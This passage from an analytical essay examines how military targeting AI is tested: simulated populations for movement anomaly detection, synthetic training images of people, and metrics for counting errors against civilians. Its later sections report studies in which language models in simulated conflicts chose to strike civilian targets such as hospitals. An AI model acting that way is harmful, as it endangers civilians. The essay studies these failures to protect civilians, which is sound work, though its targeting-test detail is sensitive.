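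Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi (2026), in *IBAD*, moved a model between countries. Their software learns typical daily routines, such as an office day or a day at home, predicts the mix for each person, and flags days that depart from it. Since nobody has labeled real abnormal days, they made some by replacing one day in each person's record. The replacement came either from a different part of that person's week or from somebody else's life. The score is the probability that the software ranks an abnormal day above a normal one, so guessing gives 0.5:

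| Test population and source of routines | Day from the same person | Day from another person | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Los Angeles, local routines | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Real Beijing, local routines | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Real Beijing, American routines | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

*NUMOSIM* (Stanford, Adari and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the simulated Los Angeles, and its generator was trained on travel surveys. The Beijing records cover only 70 people and have many gaps, so some of the drop between the first two rows probably comes from poor data. The last two rows use the same people, and there American routines lowered the score by between 0.08 and 0.13. With American routines, the software did slightly worse than guessing when the abnormal day came from the person's own life.

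When software is tested on simulated people, the results may not reveal that those people's habits came from another country. In *Uncertainty-aware Human Mobility Modeling and Anomaly Detection*, Wen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested similar software on two simulated versions of Los Angeles and on a dataset called SimJordan. They describe one activity generator for all three, trained on the American travel survey. Jordan's weekend is Friday and Saturday, so unless the developers adjusted the week, simulated Jordanians commute on Fridays, when many real Jordanians attend midday prayers. The software scored 0.83 on SimJordan and 0.82 and 0.73 on the Los Angeles versions, but these scores can't show how it would perform on real Jordanians.

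### What war changes

All these models assume that people sleep in one home, go to work or school on most days, and otherwise go where they like. War disrupts each of these habits. A simulation with fixed homes would not reproduce displacement like that in Ukraine, where Douglas Leasure and colleagues estimated from Facebook advertising data that 5.3 million people had left their home regions within three weeks of the Russian invasion in February 2022.

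In a 2022 study of phone records from Afghanistan, Xiao Hui Tai, Shikhar Mehra and Joshua Blumenstock reported that attacks with many casualties, and violence involving the Islamic State, displaced the most people, and that provincial capitals drew those who fled. *Satellite and Mobile Phone Data Reveal How Violence Affects Seasonal Migration* (2025) reports that workers kept traveling to the opium harvest even after deadly attacks, although long-term Taliban control did affect where they went. A simulation in which violence simply empties the roads would therefore leave out groups of laborers arriving in a contested district, whom a drone could mistake for fighters massing.

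Phone records contain little of what a drone's camera captures. They usually show only which cell tower a person was near, and a tower may serve several square kilometers, so they can reveal that a family left but not how it crossed a field when it heard an engine. The Taliban also forced companies to switch off towers at night in parts of Afghanistan, which left no data from the hours when observers most easily mistake civilians for fighters.

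Testers would have to add the finer behavior by hand. Streets empty under a curfew and fill within minutes when it lifts. A funeral brings dozens of men together, sometimes a few hours after a strike, and they may drive to the cemetery in a column. People who see soldiers ahead leave the road, much as the Uruzgan travelers turned away from the village. Nobody has good figures for how often people do these things, so a sensible test would vary the rates. The team could run the test with 5, 20 and 50 percent of the town's families displaced and report the drone's errors for each.

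### HAYSTAC

Military planners have used simulated populations at least since Urban Resolve filled a simulated Jakarta with civilians, and Kim and colleagues mention a later model, StateSim, that ran 100,000 agents in urban defense scenarios. Intelligence agencies instead want the simulations to learn what normal movement looks like, so that software can flag unusual movement. *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC*, from IARPA, the research arm of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains that analysts often can't observe a disruptive event directly but may notice unusual movement around it. HAYSTAC stands for Hidden Activity Signal and Trajectory Anomaly Characterization.

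The contracting notice, SAM Daily's *DOI-BAA-HAYSTAC-FY22-01* (2022), planned for work from October 2022 to March 2026. ODNI's public announcement, *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023), described alerts about "concerning anomalies" in population movements around the globe. In the trials described in IARPA's *HAYSTAC* (2025), contractors simulate a population's ordinary activity, teams insert particular movements into it, and other teams try to find them. The goals are to detect 80 percent of abnormal activity and to generate activity so ordinary that the searchers find only 10 percent of it. The IARPA document gives no results.

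HAYSTAC is intelligence research, and these documents do not connect it to choosing targets. But software that flags departures from routine would suit a drone that searches for launcher crews, and using it this way could repeat the reasoning of the team that followed Zemari Ahmadi's Corolla around Kabul.

### Normal according to the simulator

Simulated people have advantages over real data for developing such software. Real movement records are hard to make anonymous. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed in 2013 that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95 percent of 1.5 million phone users. The builder of a simulation knows what every agent is doing and why, and so can label anomalies, whereas Wen and colleagues found almost no large real datasets with such labels. Testers can also simulate rare events, such as ambushes, on demand.

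The difficulty is that the same people define normal and abnormal behavior and then score the detector against both. In the anomaly datasets that Amiri, Kim and colleagues describe, abnormal agents get hungry more often than usual, choose places of recreation at random, or skip work. At the highest setting, they skip it every time. A detector that finds these agents has recovered the simulator's rules, which would not fit a besieged town, where it is normal to be hungry and to have stopped going to work.

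Rahman, Gudavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspectral Trajectory Image for Multi-Month Trajectory Anomaly Detection*, partly avoided the problem by having an independent red team insert anomalies under rules that the developers didn't know. Their detector scored a perfect 1.00 on one simulated Tokyo, but 46 percent of the agents there were abnormal, so guessing would have scored 0.46. Two other detectors also scored 1.00. Its 0.65 on simulated Los Angeles is arguably the better result, because fewer than 1 in 200 agents there were abnormal.

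A hidden red team makes the anomalies less predictable, but the simulator still generates the normal behavior. The Tokyo detector correctly flagged one agent that had crossed 31 kilometers of the city in a morning, mostly through places it had never visited, and had made its longest stops at schools and religious buildings. A family looking for shelter after a bombardment might do the same. Rahman and colleagues say their experiments don't support basing consequential decisions about individuals on the model's predictions alone.

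Testers could measure this weakness with existing tools. Amiri, Kim and colleagues' simulation can save a town's complete state and restart it under different conditions. A team could train the detector on the town at peace, then restart the same town with closed shops, a curfew and a third of the families displaced. No fighters would be added, so every alarm in the second run would be false. Recordings of a real displaced population, from a place known to have no fighters, would make a harder test because nobody wrote the rules those people follow.

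## Synthetic images of people and the cues they teach

A simulated town determines where people go, but the drone's recognition software also has to learn what they look like. Developers can train it partly on synthetic images of people. The software learns to recognize fighters by the clothes and objects developers give the people in these images, but real fighters and civilians may not wear or carry the same things.

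### How developers make synthetic people

The usual method starts with three-dimensional figures, which artists design or scan from real people. A game engine, the software that draws video games, places the figures in a scene and renders images of it. Because the engine placed the figures, it can label every image exactly and automatically. People spent more than 25,000 hours labeling COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, according to Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Coarse-to-Fine Hierarchical Alignment for UAV-based Human Detection using Diffusion Models*.

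*PeopleSansPeople* (Erfanian Ebadi, Jhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early generator of synthetic images of people from the game-engine company Unity. It uses 28 scanned people and 39 animations, from walking to break-dancing. The program randomly changes the poses, clothing, lighting, camera and background in each picture to keep software trained on the pictures from relying on any of them. Engineers call this domain randomization. A laptop produced 10,000 labeled pictures in about three minutes.

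For *SynPlay*, Yim, Lee and colleagues (2024), some of whom work at the US Army Research Laboratory, designed 456 characters for views from drones and ground cameras. The characters include equal numbers of men and women and of each of four skin colors, and a quarter are children. To get natural movement, the team recorded people in motion-capture suits acting out traditional Korean games such as tug-of-war. But the characters are 140 to 190 centimeters tall, so none is the size of a five-year-old.

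Another method uses generative models, the technology behind AI image makers. They can create a whole picture from a description, add a person to a real photograph, or change the weather in a picture. In *Generative AI methods for synthesis of image data*, Fokkinga, Eker and colleagues (2025) caution that off-the-shelf models have learned little about military subjects because they were trained on few military pictures.

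### Why armies want synthetic people

Armies keep much of their imagery secret, and it goes out of date as equipment and doctrine change. Cost and privacy are further reasons to use synthetic images, according to *The Evolving Role of Synthetic Data in GEOINT Tradecraft* (2023), a paper from USGIF, an industry association for satellite and map intelligence. Images of wounded or surrendering people are especially hard to collect. Erfanian Ebadi and colleagues note that even falls and injuries are almost impossible to photograph on purpose, whereas a simulated person can collapse in any position.

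Public military datasets may also leave civilians out. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 drone pictures with seven labels, and "soldier" is the only label for people. Software trained on these pictures can only call a farmer a soldier or ignore him. The researchers also imitated thermal images by turning the pictures gray and coloring the bright areas as hot, so a white shirt can look hotter than a black truck with its engine running.

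### What synthetic pictures add

Synthetic pictures work best as preparation for training on real ones. Erfanian Ebadi and colleagues trained software to find people's joints and scored it out of 100 on real photographs. It scored at most 4.9 when trained only on synthetic pictures, 6.4 when trained only on 641 real ones, and 44.4 when trained on synthetic pictures and then on the same 641 real ones. With 64,115 real photographs, training on synthetic pictures first raised the score only from 62.0 to 63.5.

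Yim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained software to find people from the air. These are the scores of their smallest detector on three collections of real drone images:

| Test images | Synthetic training only | Real training only | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDrone | 11.8 | 47.4 | 49.3 |
| Okutama-Action | 40.9 | 75.2 | 81.6 |
| Semantic Drone | 12.2 | 77.2 | 90.3 |

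The variety of the synthetic images mattered as well as their number. Pretraining the detector on an older synthetic collection, whose figures had only three poses, lowered its VisDrone score by two points.

Li and colleagues tried to make synthetic people look more real. Their method recolors each picture to match real drone photographs, redraws the small figures in finer detail and removes those that look wrong. With 500 synthetic pictures and 20 real ones, the method raised scores on four collections by between 3.6 and 14.1 points. But the removal step tends to keep figures that resemble an average of real examples. Someone lying wounded or sitting in a wheelchair doesn't resemble that average, so the step might remove such people along with the errors.

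TNO's research on simulated training images concerns vehicles. In *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues trained a detector to identify 15 types of military vehicle. When trained only on simulated images, it scored 34 out of 100 on real photographs. Adding two real photographs of each type to the training set raised the score to 56, and adding 24 of each raised it to 76. In a simpler test with four types, the score fell whenever the researchers reduced variety in any one feature, such as background, viewing angle or paint. A few dozen real photographs of surrendering soldiers might similarly help a person detector, though people change shape far more than trucks.

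The experiments on images of people measure whether software finds a person or a body joint, not whether it can tell a fighter from a civilian.

### A perfect score from detecting rifles

Suppose the drone's developers generate images of 10,000 fighters in uniform, all with rifles, and 10,000 civilians in ordinary clothes, all with empty hands. Software that looks only for a long, thin object in someone's hands will classify all of these images correctly, along with any new ones from the same generator. Domain randomization doesn't prevent this, because the developers varied the light and the background but still gave rifles to all of the fighters and none of the civilians.

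The drone then flies over a real district and sees six people:

| Person | What the software reports | Actual status |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer with a hoe on his shoulder | Fighter | Civilian |
| Journalist with a long camera lens | Fighter | Civilian |
| Guard with a rifle outside a grain store | Fighter | Civilian, if he only keeps out thieves |
| Child with empty hands | Civilian | Civilian |
| Wheelchair user | Nobody there, because the training pictures had no wheelchairs | Civilian |
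| Fighter in work clothes with a hidden rifle | Civilian | Fighter |

The software is right only about the child, and it would get the child wrong too if the child picked up a stick.

Better pictures could correct three of these errors. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector for security cameras whose training pictures include harmless hand-held objects that resemble weapons. Training penalizes the detector whenever it reports a weapon in one of these pictures. Pictures of hoes and cameras could similarly train the drone's software not to mistake those objects for weapons, and pictures of wheelchair users would help it detect wheelchair users.

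The guard and the disguised fighter are harder cases. The developers could generate images of armed civilians and unarmed fighters, which would stop the software from treating every rifle as proof that someone is a fighter. But the images would not supply a better cue, so the software's confidence about these two people should drop. That is still an improvement, because an operator can apply the presumption of civilian status only if the software reports its uncertainty.

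### People the software misses

Researchers have measured how well software recognizes different groups of people, mostly in ordinary photographs. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph of the face. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. In 2019 Benjamin Wilson and colleagues found that pedestrian detectors did about five percentage points worse on people with darker skin. In 2023 Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors and found gaps of about 20 points between adults and children, 7.5 points between light and dark skin, and 1 point between men and women.

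These gaps will be different for a drone with a thermal camera. Skin of every color gives off heat about equally well, so skin tone should matter little. Size should matter more, because a child 1.1 meters tall covers only about 40 percent as many pixels as an adult of 1.75 meters with the same proportions. Posture and dress may matter too, because a wheelchair or a long robe changes a person's outline. Testers could measure the effect of dress by filming the same role player at the same distance in a uniform, a work jacket and a robe.

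*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines the legal consequences of such gaps. It defines bias as an unintended, systematic and unfair inclination toward or against certain people. Software that mistakes hunters for fighters can lead an army to violate the rule of distinction. If software fails to detect a wheelchair user beside a launcher, the operator may approve a strike without knowing that anyone is there. That affects proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain, and the duty to take precautions. Both cases are SIPRI's illustrations of how harm could happen, and they do not measure how often it does.

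SIPRI also points out that a war changes the population. More people become disabled, for example, so a training set that matched the district before the war may not match it two years later.

### Attempts to tell fighters from civilians

Public datasets that label both fighters and civilians seem to be scarce, though one on Kaggle, a data-sharing site, has separate classes for soldiers and civilians.

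*HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (Sawarkar, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that deliberately used the rifle shortcut. It was designed to help security forces in situations such as hostage-taking. Its software drew a red box around anyone holding a gun, labelled them a probable terrorist, and drew a green box around anyone unarmed. It was wrong 40 percent of the time on noisy video. Modern detectors would find guns much more reliably, but even a flawless one would put the grain-store guard in a red box. The researchers acknowledged part of this problem and suggested that a later version could tell armed servicemen from unknown gunmen.

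*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes that autonomous weapons recognize people who are surrendering or wounded, partly by their posture. It suggests that a training set "could be built up" from the many war videos on the internet, with a balanced mix of combatants and non-combatants by day and night. These videos would be hard to label reliably, because a viewer can usually judge a stranger's status only from clothes and weapons. The labels would therefore teach the software the same shortcuts as the synthetic pictures. Reliable labels have to come from outside the picture, for example from an investigation on the ground or a role player's card.

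### Whether pictures can settle a person's status

One side of the debate blames errors about people mainly on poor data. SIPRI recommends representative datasets and tests for bias, though it also says nobody can remove bias entirely and armies need limits on how they use such systems. In a 2021 report for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Katherine Chandler argued that armies should take gender into account throughout the development of military AI.

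The experiments with synthetic people support this side on the task of finding people. Variety in the images raised the scores, and it helped most where real pictures were few. But more pictures of a group do not always help. Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian specialist in inclusive design, tested self-driving car software in a simulation with a friend who pushes her wheelchair backward with her feet. The simulated cars hit her. After the software had trained on more pictures of wheelchair users, it hit her with greater confidence, apparently because it had learned that wheelchairs move forward. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that developers need more varied behavior within each group as well as more people from it.

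Others argue that no set of pictures can settle whether someone is a fighter or a civilian, because that status is not visible. This argument is strongest where fighters wear no uniforms. In a hypothetical district of 5,000 people, 100 are fighters, and 60 of them carry rifles openly. Of the other 4,900, 5 percent, or 245, also carry rifles to guard sheep or homes. A perfect rifle detector would find 305 people, only about one in five of them fighters, and more training pictures would not change that share.

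Developers may be tempted to fill the gap with a proxy, an indirect sign of the fact they cannot see. SIPRI's *Bias in Military AI* (2024) gives the example of assuming that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will warned in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025) that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it. This can happen in the rifle example if most of the armed men in the pictures are fighters and the software ends up treating all armed men as fighters.

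Still, a person's status is sometimes visible. In a war between armies in uniform, a picture often shows that someone is a soldier. People also signal some kinds of protection with a white flag, raised hands or a red cross on a roof. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard detector marking red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile hospital, and describes recognizing basic signs of surrender as difficult at worst, "but not impossible." Recognizing soldiers who can no longer fight is a more tentative hope, since a badly wounded soldier may be unable to signal.

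In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, rather than relying on better recognition. It cited ethical concerns and the need to protect civilians and combatants who are out of the fight. The reconnaissance drone would fall outside such a ban, but its operator sees the software's labels before approving a target. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that software meant to support human judgment can weaken it.

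Better pictures therefore help most with finding people and recognizing visible signs of protection, and much less with deciding who is a fighter. A sensible design would use recognition mainly to stop attacks. Bruun and Bo (2025) argue in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that bias matters especially for precautions in attack. A warning about a child or a pair of raised hands would help with those precautions.

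The drone could label everyone simply as a person, add such warnings, and leave judgments about status to people who have other intelligence. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) uses a single "person" class in a military test, though mainly to evaluate models trained on civilian pictures. An enemy could abuse the warnings by painting red crosses on launchers, which the law forbids. Testers should therefore include false emblems and count the launchers that the drone lets go because of them.

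## Counting distinction errors against simulated civilians

After the drone has flown over its simulated villages, testers must calculate an error rate from its labels. The most important error for distinction is nominating a civilian as a target. The same flight can give very different rates depending on how testers count these errors, and the true rate can be high even if they count none.

### Decisions before the count

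Suppose a farmer takes a minute to cross a field while the drone's camera records ten pictures a second. For three seconds his hoe looks like a rifle, so the software labels him a fighter and nominates him. The operator rejects the nomination. Testers could score this in four ways:

| Unit | Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frame (one picture) | Count mislabeled frames | 30 errors in 600, or 5% |
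| Track (the software's record of one person) | Use the label that most frames gave | No error |
| Encounter (one occasion when the drone sees a person) | Count any nomination | One error in one encounter |
| Engagement (an attack) | Count attacks on civilians | No attack, so nothing to score |

The encounter is the best unit for counting this drone's errors, because nominating the farmer as a target even once makes his life depend on the operator. Engagements are also worth counting because they measure the combined performance of the drone and the operator. Frames are a poor unit because they make 600 pictures of one farmer look like 600 separate pieces of evidence.

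*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a DARPA-funded benchmark that scores the ethical performance of autonomous systems in simulation. In its vehicle-recognition example, a run counts as a success if the software detects the vehicle in at least half the frames that show it, and the results are averaged over the runs. This rule is sensible for finding vehicles, but if testers applied it to civilians, a run in which the software labeled a farmer a fighter in 49 percent of frames would count as a success.

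Testers also need to record each person's true status so they can check the system's labels against it. This status usually comes from a role player's card or the simulation's own records, so it repeats any wrong assumptions in them. It can change during an encounter, for example when a fighter drops his rifle and raises his hands. If nobody could judge a person's status from the air, the best record is "unclear," and the right answer is to refer the case to a human.

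Testers need a separate rule for counting referrals. Suppose the drone sees 100 civilians, labels 88 of them civilians and 2 fighters, and refers 10 to the operator without a label. Its error rate is 2 percent if a referral counts as correct and 12 percent if it counts as an error. If the operator then wrongly approves 3 of the 10 as targets, 5 civilians are in danger, 2 because of the drone and 3 because of the operator. Testers should report errors, referrals and the operator's mistakes separately, because a drone that referred everyone would make no errors of its own but would save the operator no work.

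The last decision is whether to count bystanders' deaths as distinction errors. If the drone correctly labels a launcher and the woman beside it, and a strike on the launcher kills her, the drone has made no distinction error. Whether the strike was lawful depends on proportionality and precautions. Counting her death as a distinction error would blame the software for a commander's judgment, but ignoring it would give a perfect score to a drone that marks launchers in crowded markets without a warning.

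Diller and colleagues scored how well a system classified civilians separately from how often it marked targets near them. They tested a simulated quadcopter that searched for military targets such as a mobile radar. It classified civilians and their vehicles well but often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy scenarios, which a single combined score could have hidden. They concluded that it should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be present.

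### Accuracy, precision and recall

The Department of Defense's 2024 manual for AI-enabled systems requires test strategies to include metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall." For the drone, let TP be the number of fighters it labels fighters, FP the civilians it labels fighters, TN the civilians it labels civilians, and FN the fighters it labels civilians. Then

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN),

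precision = TP / (TP + FP),

recall = TP / (TP + FN).

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right. Precision is the share of people labeled fighters who really are fighters, and recall is the share of fighters whom the software finds. Here is an invented test with 1,000 people:

| | Labeled fighter | Labeled civilian |
|---|---|---|
| 980 fighters | 980 | 0 |
| 20 civilians | 10 | 10 |

The software has mislabeled half the civilians, even though its accuracy is 990/1,000, or 99 percent, its precision is 980/990, also 99 percent, and its recall is 100 percent.

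The missing figure is the error rate per civilian, FP / (FP + TN), which here is 10/20, or 50 percent. Accuracy and precision depend on the mix of people in the test, a problem that also affects air-defense alarms, but this rate does not. Testers can get the same information by treating "civilian" as the class to detect and calculating recall, which is also 50 percent here. Anyone who promises 95 percent recall in a test plan therefore has to specify the class.

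The manual does not require an error rate per civilian, but it would allow one, since it tells planners to explain how they will tailor additional metrics to the mission. Its example of system safety is about avoiding unnecessary harm to "users, equipment, or other systems" and does not mention civilians.

### What zero errors can prove

Suppose the drone makes no errors in 300 encounters with simulated civilians. If the encounters are independent, the arithmetic used for the printed decals gives an upper 95 percent confidence bound of about 1 percent on the error rate, since (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. For large tests, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of encounters. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley. Under this rule, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent encounters without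 an error.

The shortcut overstates the bound in very small tests, where the exact formula is better. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026), language models defended an area against simulated drones while birds and civilian drones flew nearby. In five episodes, the stronger model never lost a defender by colliding with a bird or a civilian drone, while each team using a cheaper model lost three to five. That is good evidence that the stronger model is better at avoiding these collisions. But with no losses in five episodes, the exact upper bound on the share of episodes with a loss is still 45 percent.

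Independence is the harder condition to meet. A simulation's 300 encounters may reuse 15 characters 20 times each. If the software recognizes the woman with the basket once, it will probably recognize her the next time, so each repetition adds less information than a new person would. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of encounters per character and ρ is the correlation between results for the same character. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. Dividing 300 by 10.5 gives an effective sample of about 29 encounters, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent.

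The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. It measures how far errors concentrate on the same characters, so testers cannot check it with a test that produced no errors. The bound would be about 3 percent with a correlation of 0.1, and about 18 percent with a correlation of 1, where the sample would effectively be 15 people. Testers could borrow an estimate from an older version of the software that did make errors, or report the bound for several values, but using more characters would be better. Unity's generator has 28 scanned people, so even 10,000 of its pictures could not bring the bound below about 10 percent if the software always gave the same person the same label.

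Bad decisions do cluster in practice. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated conflicts, 30 for each of three language models that newer ones have since replaced. In each conflict, one model controlled six countries for 14 turns and could choose to strike civilian targets such as hospitals. Llama 3.1 did so in 20 of its 30 runs, and Gemini 2.5 did so in 5. For both models, though, the runs with at least one such strike averaged more than five strikes. Counting every strike as an independent event would have made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

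The choice of unit also changed one of Drinkall's conclusions. GPT-4o ordered an average of 1.50 civilian strikes per run and Llama 3.1 ordered 3.47, a difference that could be due to chance. When Drinkall counted only whether a run contained any civilian strike, GPT-4o did significantly better than Llama 3.1.

A bound applies only to the kinds of people included in the test. If all 15 characters are adults who walk upright, the 10 percent figure does not apply to a child, or to a man crawling out of a ditch.

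### Penalties, limits and weights

Testers often combine errors against civilians with military results in one score. The simplest method adds points for enemy losses and subtracts points for civilian losses. In reinforcement learning, such a score is the reward, so the point values also affect how the system learns to behave.

Some published scoring systems have no entry for civilians. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype for planning small attacks, in which a simulated squad learns to attack an enemy squad in a model of a training village. The squad gains 0.45 points for each enemy killed and another 5 for destroying the whole enemy squad. It loses 0.50 for each friendly death and 0.002 for bumping into an obstacle. If Corbett added villagers without changing these values, the squad would lose no points for killing them.

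Adding the same penalty for a dead villager as for a dead soldier would help very little. Destroying a squad of ten would earn 9.5 points, so the attackers could kill 18 villagers and still have a positive score. A single shot would raise the expected score whenever the chance that the person was an enemy exceeded 0.50 / (0.45 + 0.50), or about 53 percent. That threshold is hard to reconcile with the presumption of civilian status. The penalty would have to be about 45 points to make the attackers wait until they were 99 percent sure the person was an enemy.

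Very large penalties can backfire, as can rewards that would keep a launcher crew in its barn all day. In Corbett's first training setup, the squad averaged 7.75 points without killing anyone. Corbett thinks the squad settled too early on a mediocre route. The small bonuses for moving closer to the enemy may also have added up. A squad that faced a penalty of 45 points per villager might learn to stay out of the village.

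*A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) uses Atlatl, a simple combat simulator from the Naval Postgraduate School. The paper's score counts damage to each side and control of cities, but not harm to the people living there. Atlatl lets users change the scoring, so civilians could be added. Leaving them out makes sense in both projects, which study whether software can learn to fight at all, but it becomes a problem if somebody later uses the resulting red or blue force in a test of distinction.

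Other benchmarks include civilians but penalize errors only in military terms. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion*, Acharya, Goyette and colleagues (2026) gave language models command of a team defending an area against drones. Each contact had a 15 percent chance of being a harmless civilian drone. Chasing one wasted the defenders' time but lost no points. In the later game by Ullah and colleagues, a team that hit a civilian drone lost a defender. Neither penalty reflects harm to the drone's owner.

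Acharya and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned defenders to civilian drones 134 times in 80 games. At the benchmark's odds, those games would contain only about 25 civilian drones, so the model must have assigned defenders to many of them repeatedly. Calculating an error rate per civilian drone requires the number of different civilian drones the model assigned defenders to, not the total number of assignments.

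Choosing the weights is a moral judgment, even if software does the calculation. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) presents a way to automatically derive weights for force protection and proportionality when testing simulated autonomous weapons. Automation makes thousands of runs practical and treats each one consistently. But a system can weigh only the civilians it has detected, so an undetected family in a cellar would not affect its decision.

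#### Hard limits

A hard limit rules out certain actions whatever the reward. *Scalable Semantic Non-Markovian Simulation Proxy for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a simulated battle that uses both a heavy penalty and a hard limit. The penalty trains units not to drive into mountains but doesn't guarantee that they won't, so the simulator also blocks any such move. The block works because the simulator has the location of every mountain. A simulator also has a record of who is a civilian, but a real drone has to rely on its own labels, so a limit based on them would fail for the people it mislabels.

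Testers can also fail any drone that nominates even one civilian. This rule is easy to understand, but it favors small tests. A drone with a true error rate of 0.1 percent has about a 90 percent chance of passing 100 independent encounters and only a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000. The rule has to specify the number of encounters, or a program manager worried about failing will choose a low one.

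A single score can hide a complete failure. In a worked example by Diller and colleagues, a system meets two requirements with difficulty levels of 30 and 80, and its score is the lower figure, 30. In the next run it fails the easier requirement, and its score rises to 80 because the rule ignores failed requirements. A separate confidence figure falls from 100 to 50 percent. They wanted to track successes and failures independently, which is reasonable as long as everyone reads both numbers. If the easier requirement were to avoid marking targets beside bystanders, a reader who saw only the score would prefer the run in which the system failed it.

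#### Severity weights

Weights can make a strike on a hospital count for more than a strike on a bridge. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure, averaged from three real attacks on similar targets. The figure is 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. Military targets have no figure, so bombing a barracks next to a school adds nothing to the total. Drinkall describes the figures as relative indicators for comparing models, not forecasts of deaths.

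Averaging harm over the number of strikes can make a model look better when it attacks more places. One of Drinkall's measures is the average harm score per civilian or dual-use strike. A model that hits one hospital scores 210. If it also hits nine bridges, the average falls to 25.5, although the total rises to 255. Testers should therefore report the total as well.

#### Results by type of person and scenario

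The plainest alternative is to skip the combined score and publish the counts. These invented results come from 300 independent encounters:

| Simulated civilians | Encounters | Wrong nominations | Error rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with empty hands | 240 | 0 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Children | 30 | 0 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Adults carrying tools | 25 | 2 | 8% | 23% |
| Wheelchair users | 5 | 0 | 0% | 45% |
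| All | 300 | 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |

The overall rate doesn't show the likely problem with tools or the lack of evidence about wheelchair users. A breakdown by group shows both, but smaller groups have wider bounds. The team can fix this by deciding before the test which groups matter and giving each enough encounters.

Diller and colleagues generated 215 scenario configurations with only 12 levels of difficulty, because the easiest condition in each configuration sets its level. In their example, a scene with light rain and a scene with light fog can have the same level. Sorting results by level alone would therefore not show whether rain or fog caused an error.

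### Using a simulated rate

Simulated error rates, like scripted launchers, are most useful for comparing versions of the drone. Suppose the old and new software see the same 300 encounters and their results differ in ten of them, with the new version right in nine. If the versions were equally good, the chance of the new one being right in at least nine of the ten would be about 1 percent. The test can support the conclusion that the new version is better even if the simulated civilians are too easy to identify, because both versions face the same ones.

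For that comparison to hold outside the simulator, the improvement must come from something that also exists in the real world, such as better handling of hoes, and not from familiarity with how the simulator draws hands. The ten encounters must also involve different characters. Finding types of failure requires less. One simulated error with a wheelchair user is enough reason to film a real wheelchair user on a range and check whether the error also occurs there.

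The objection to publishing a rate is that people will forget where it came from. A figure of 0.3 percent per simulated encounter may appear in a briefing as "99.7 percent accurate." A commander might then expect about six wrong nominations a day from a drone that observes 2,000 civilians, even though the displaced families it observes behave nothing like the simulated villagers. The danger is real if readers drop the conditions and therefore relax their own checks. Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to trust their software, which suggests that people can relax their checks in this way.

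Secrecy is a poor answer because it leaves the commander with a guess or the manufacturer's claim. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious upper bounds may also backfire when used in later calculations. Suppose human spotters wrongly nominate 0.5 percent of civilians, and the drone has made no errors in 300 independent encounters. A planner who enters the 1 percent upper bound as the drone's error rate will keep the spotters, while one who starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely gets an average of 1 in 302, or 0.33 percent, and will choose the drone.

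Winkler and colleagues prefer to use all the available information, including what people knew before the test, because different ways of assuming no prior knowledge can give conflicting advice. For the drone, that information includes how earlier versions performed in simulation and then on the range. If they did three times worse on the range, the planner should expect a similar gap this time, and the spotters may be the better choice after all.

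A published error rate also has to cover every attempt at the test. A drone with a true error rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 independent encounters without an error. If its developers can repeat the test ten times with new encounters, they have about a 40 percent chance of at least one error-free run, even if they never improve the software.
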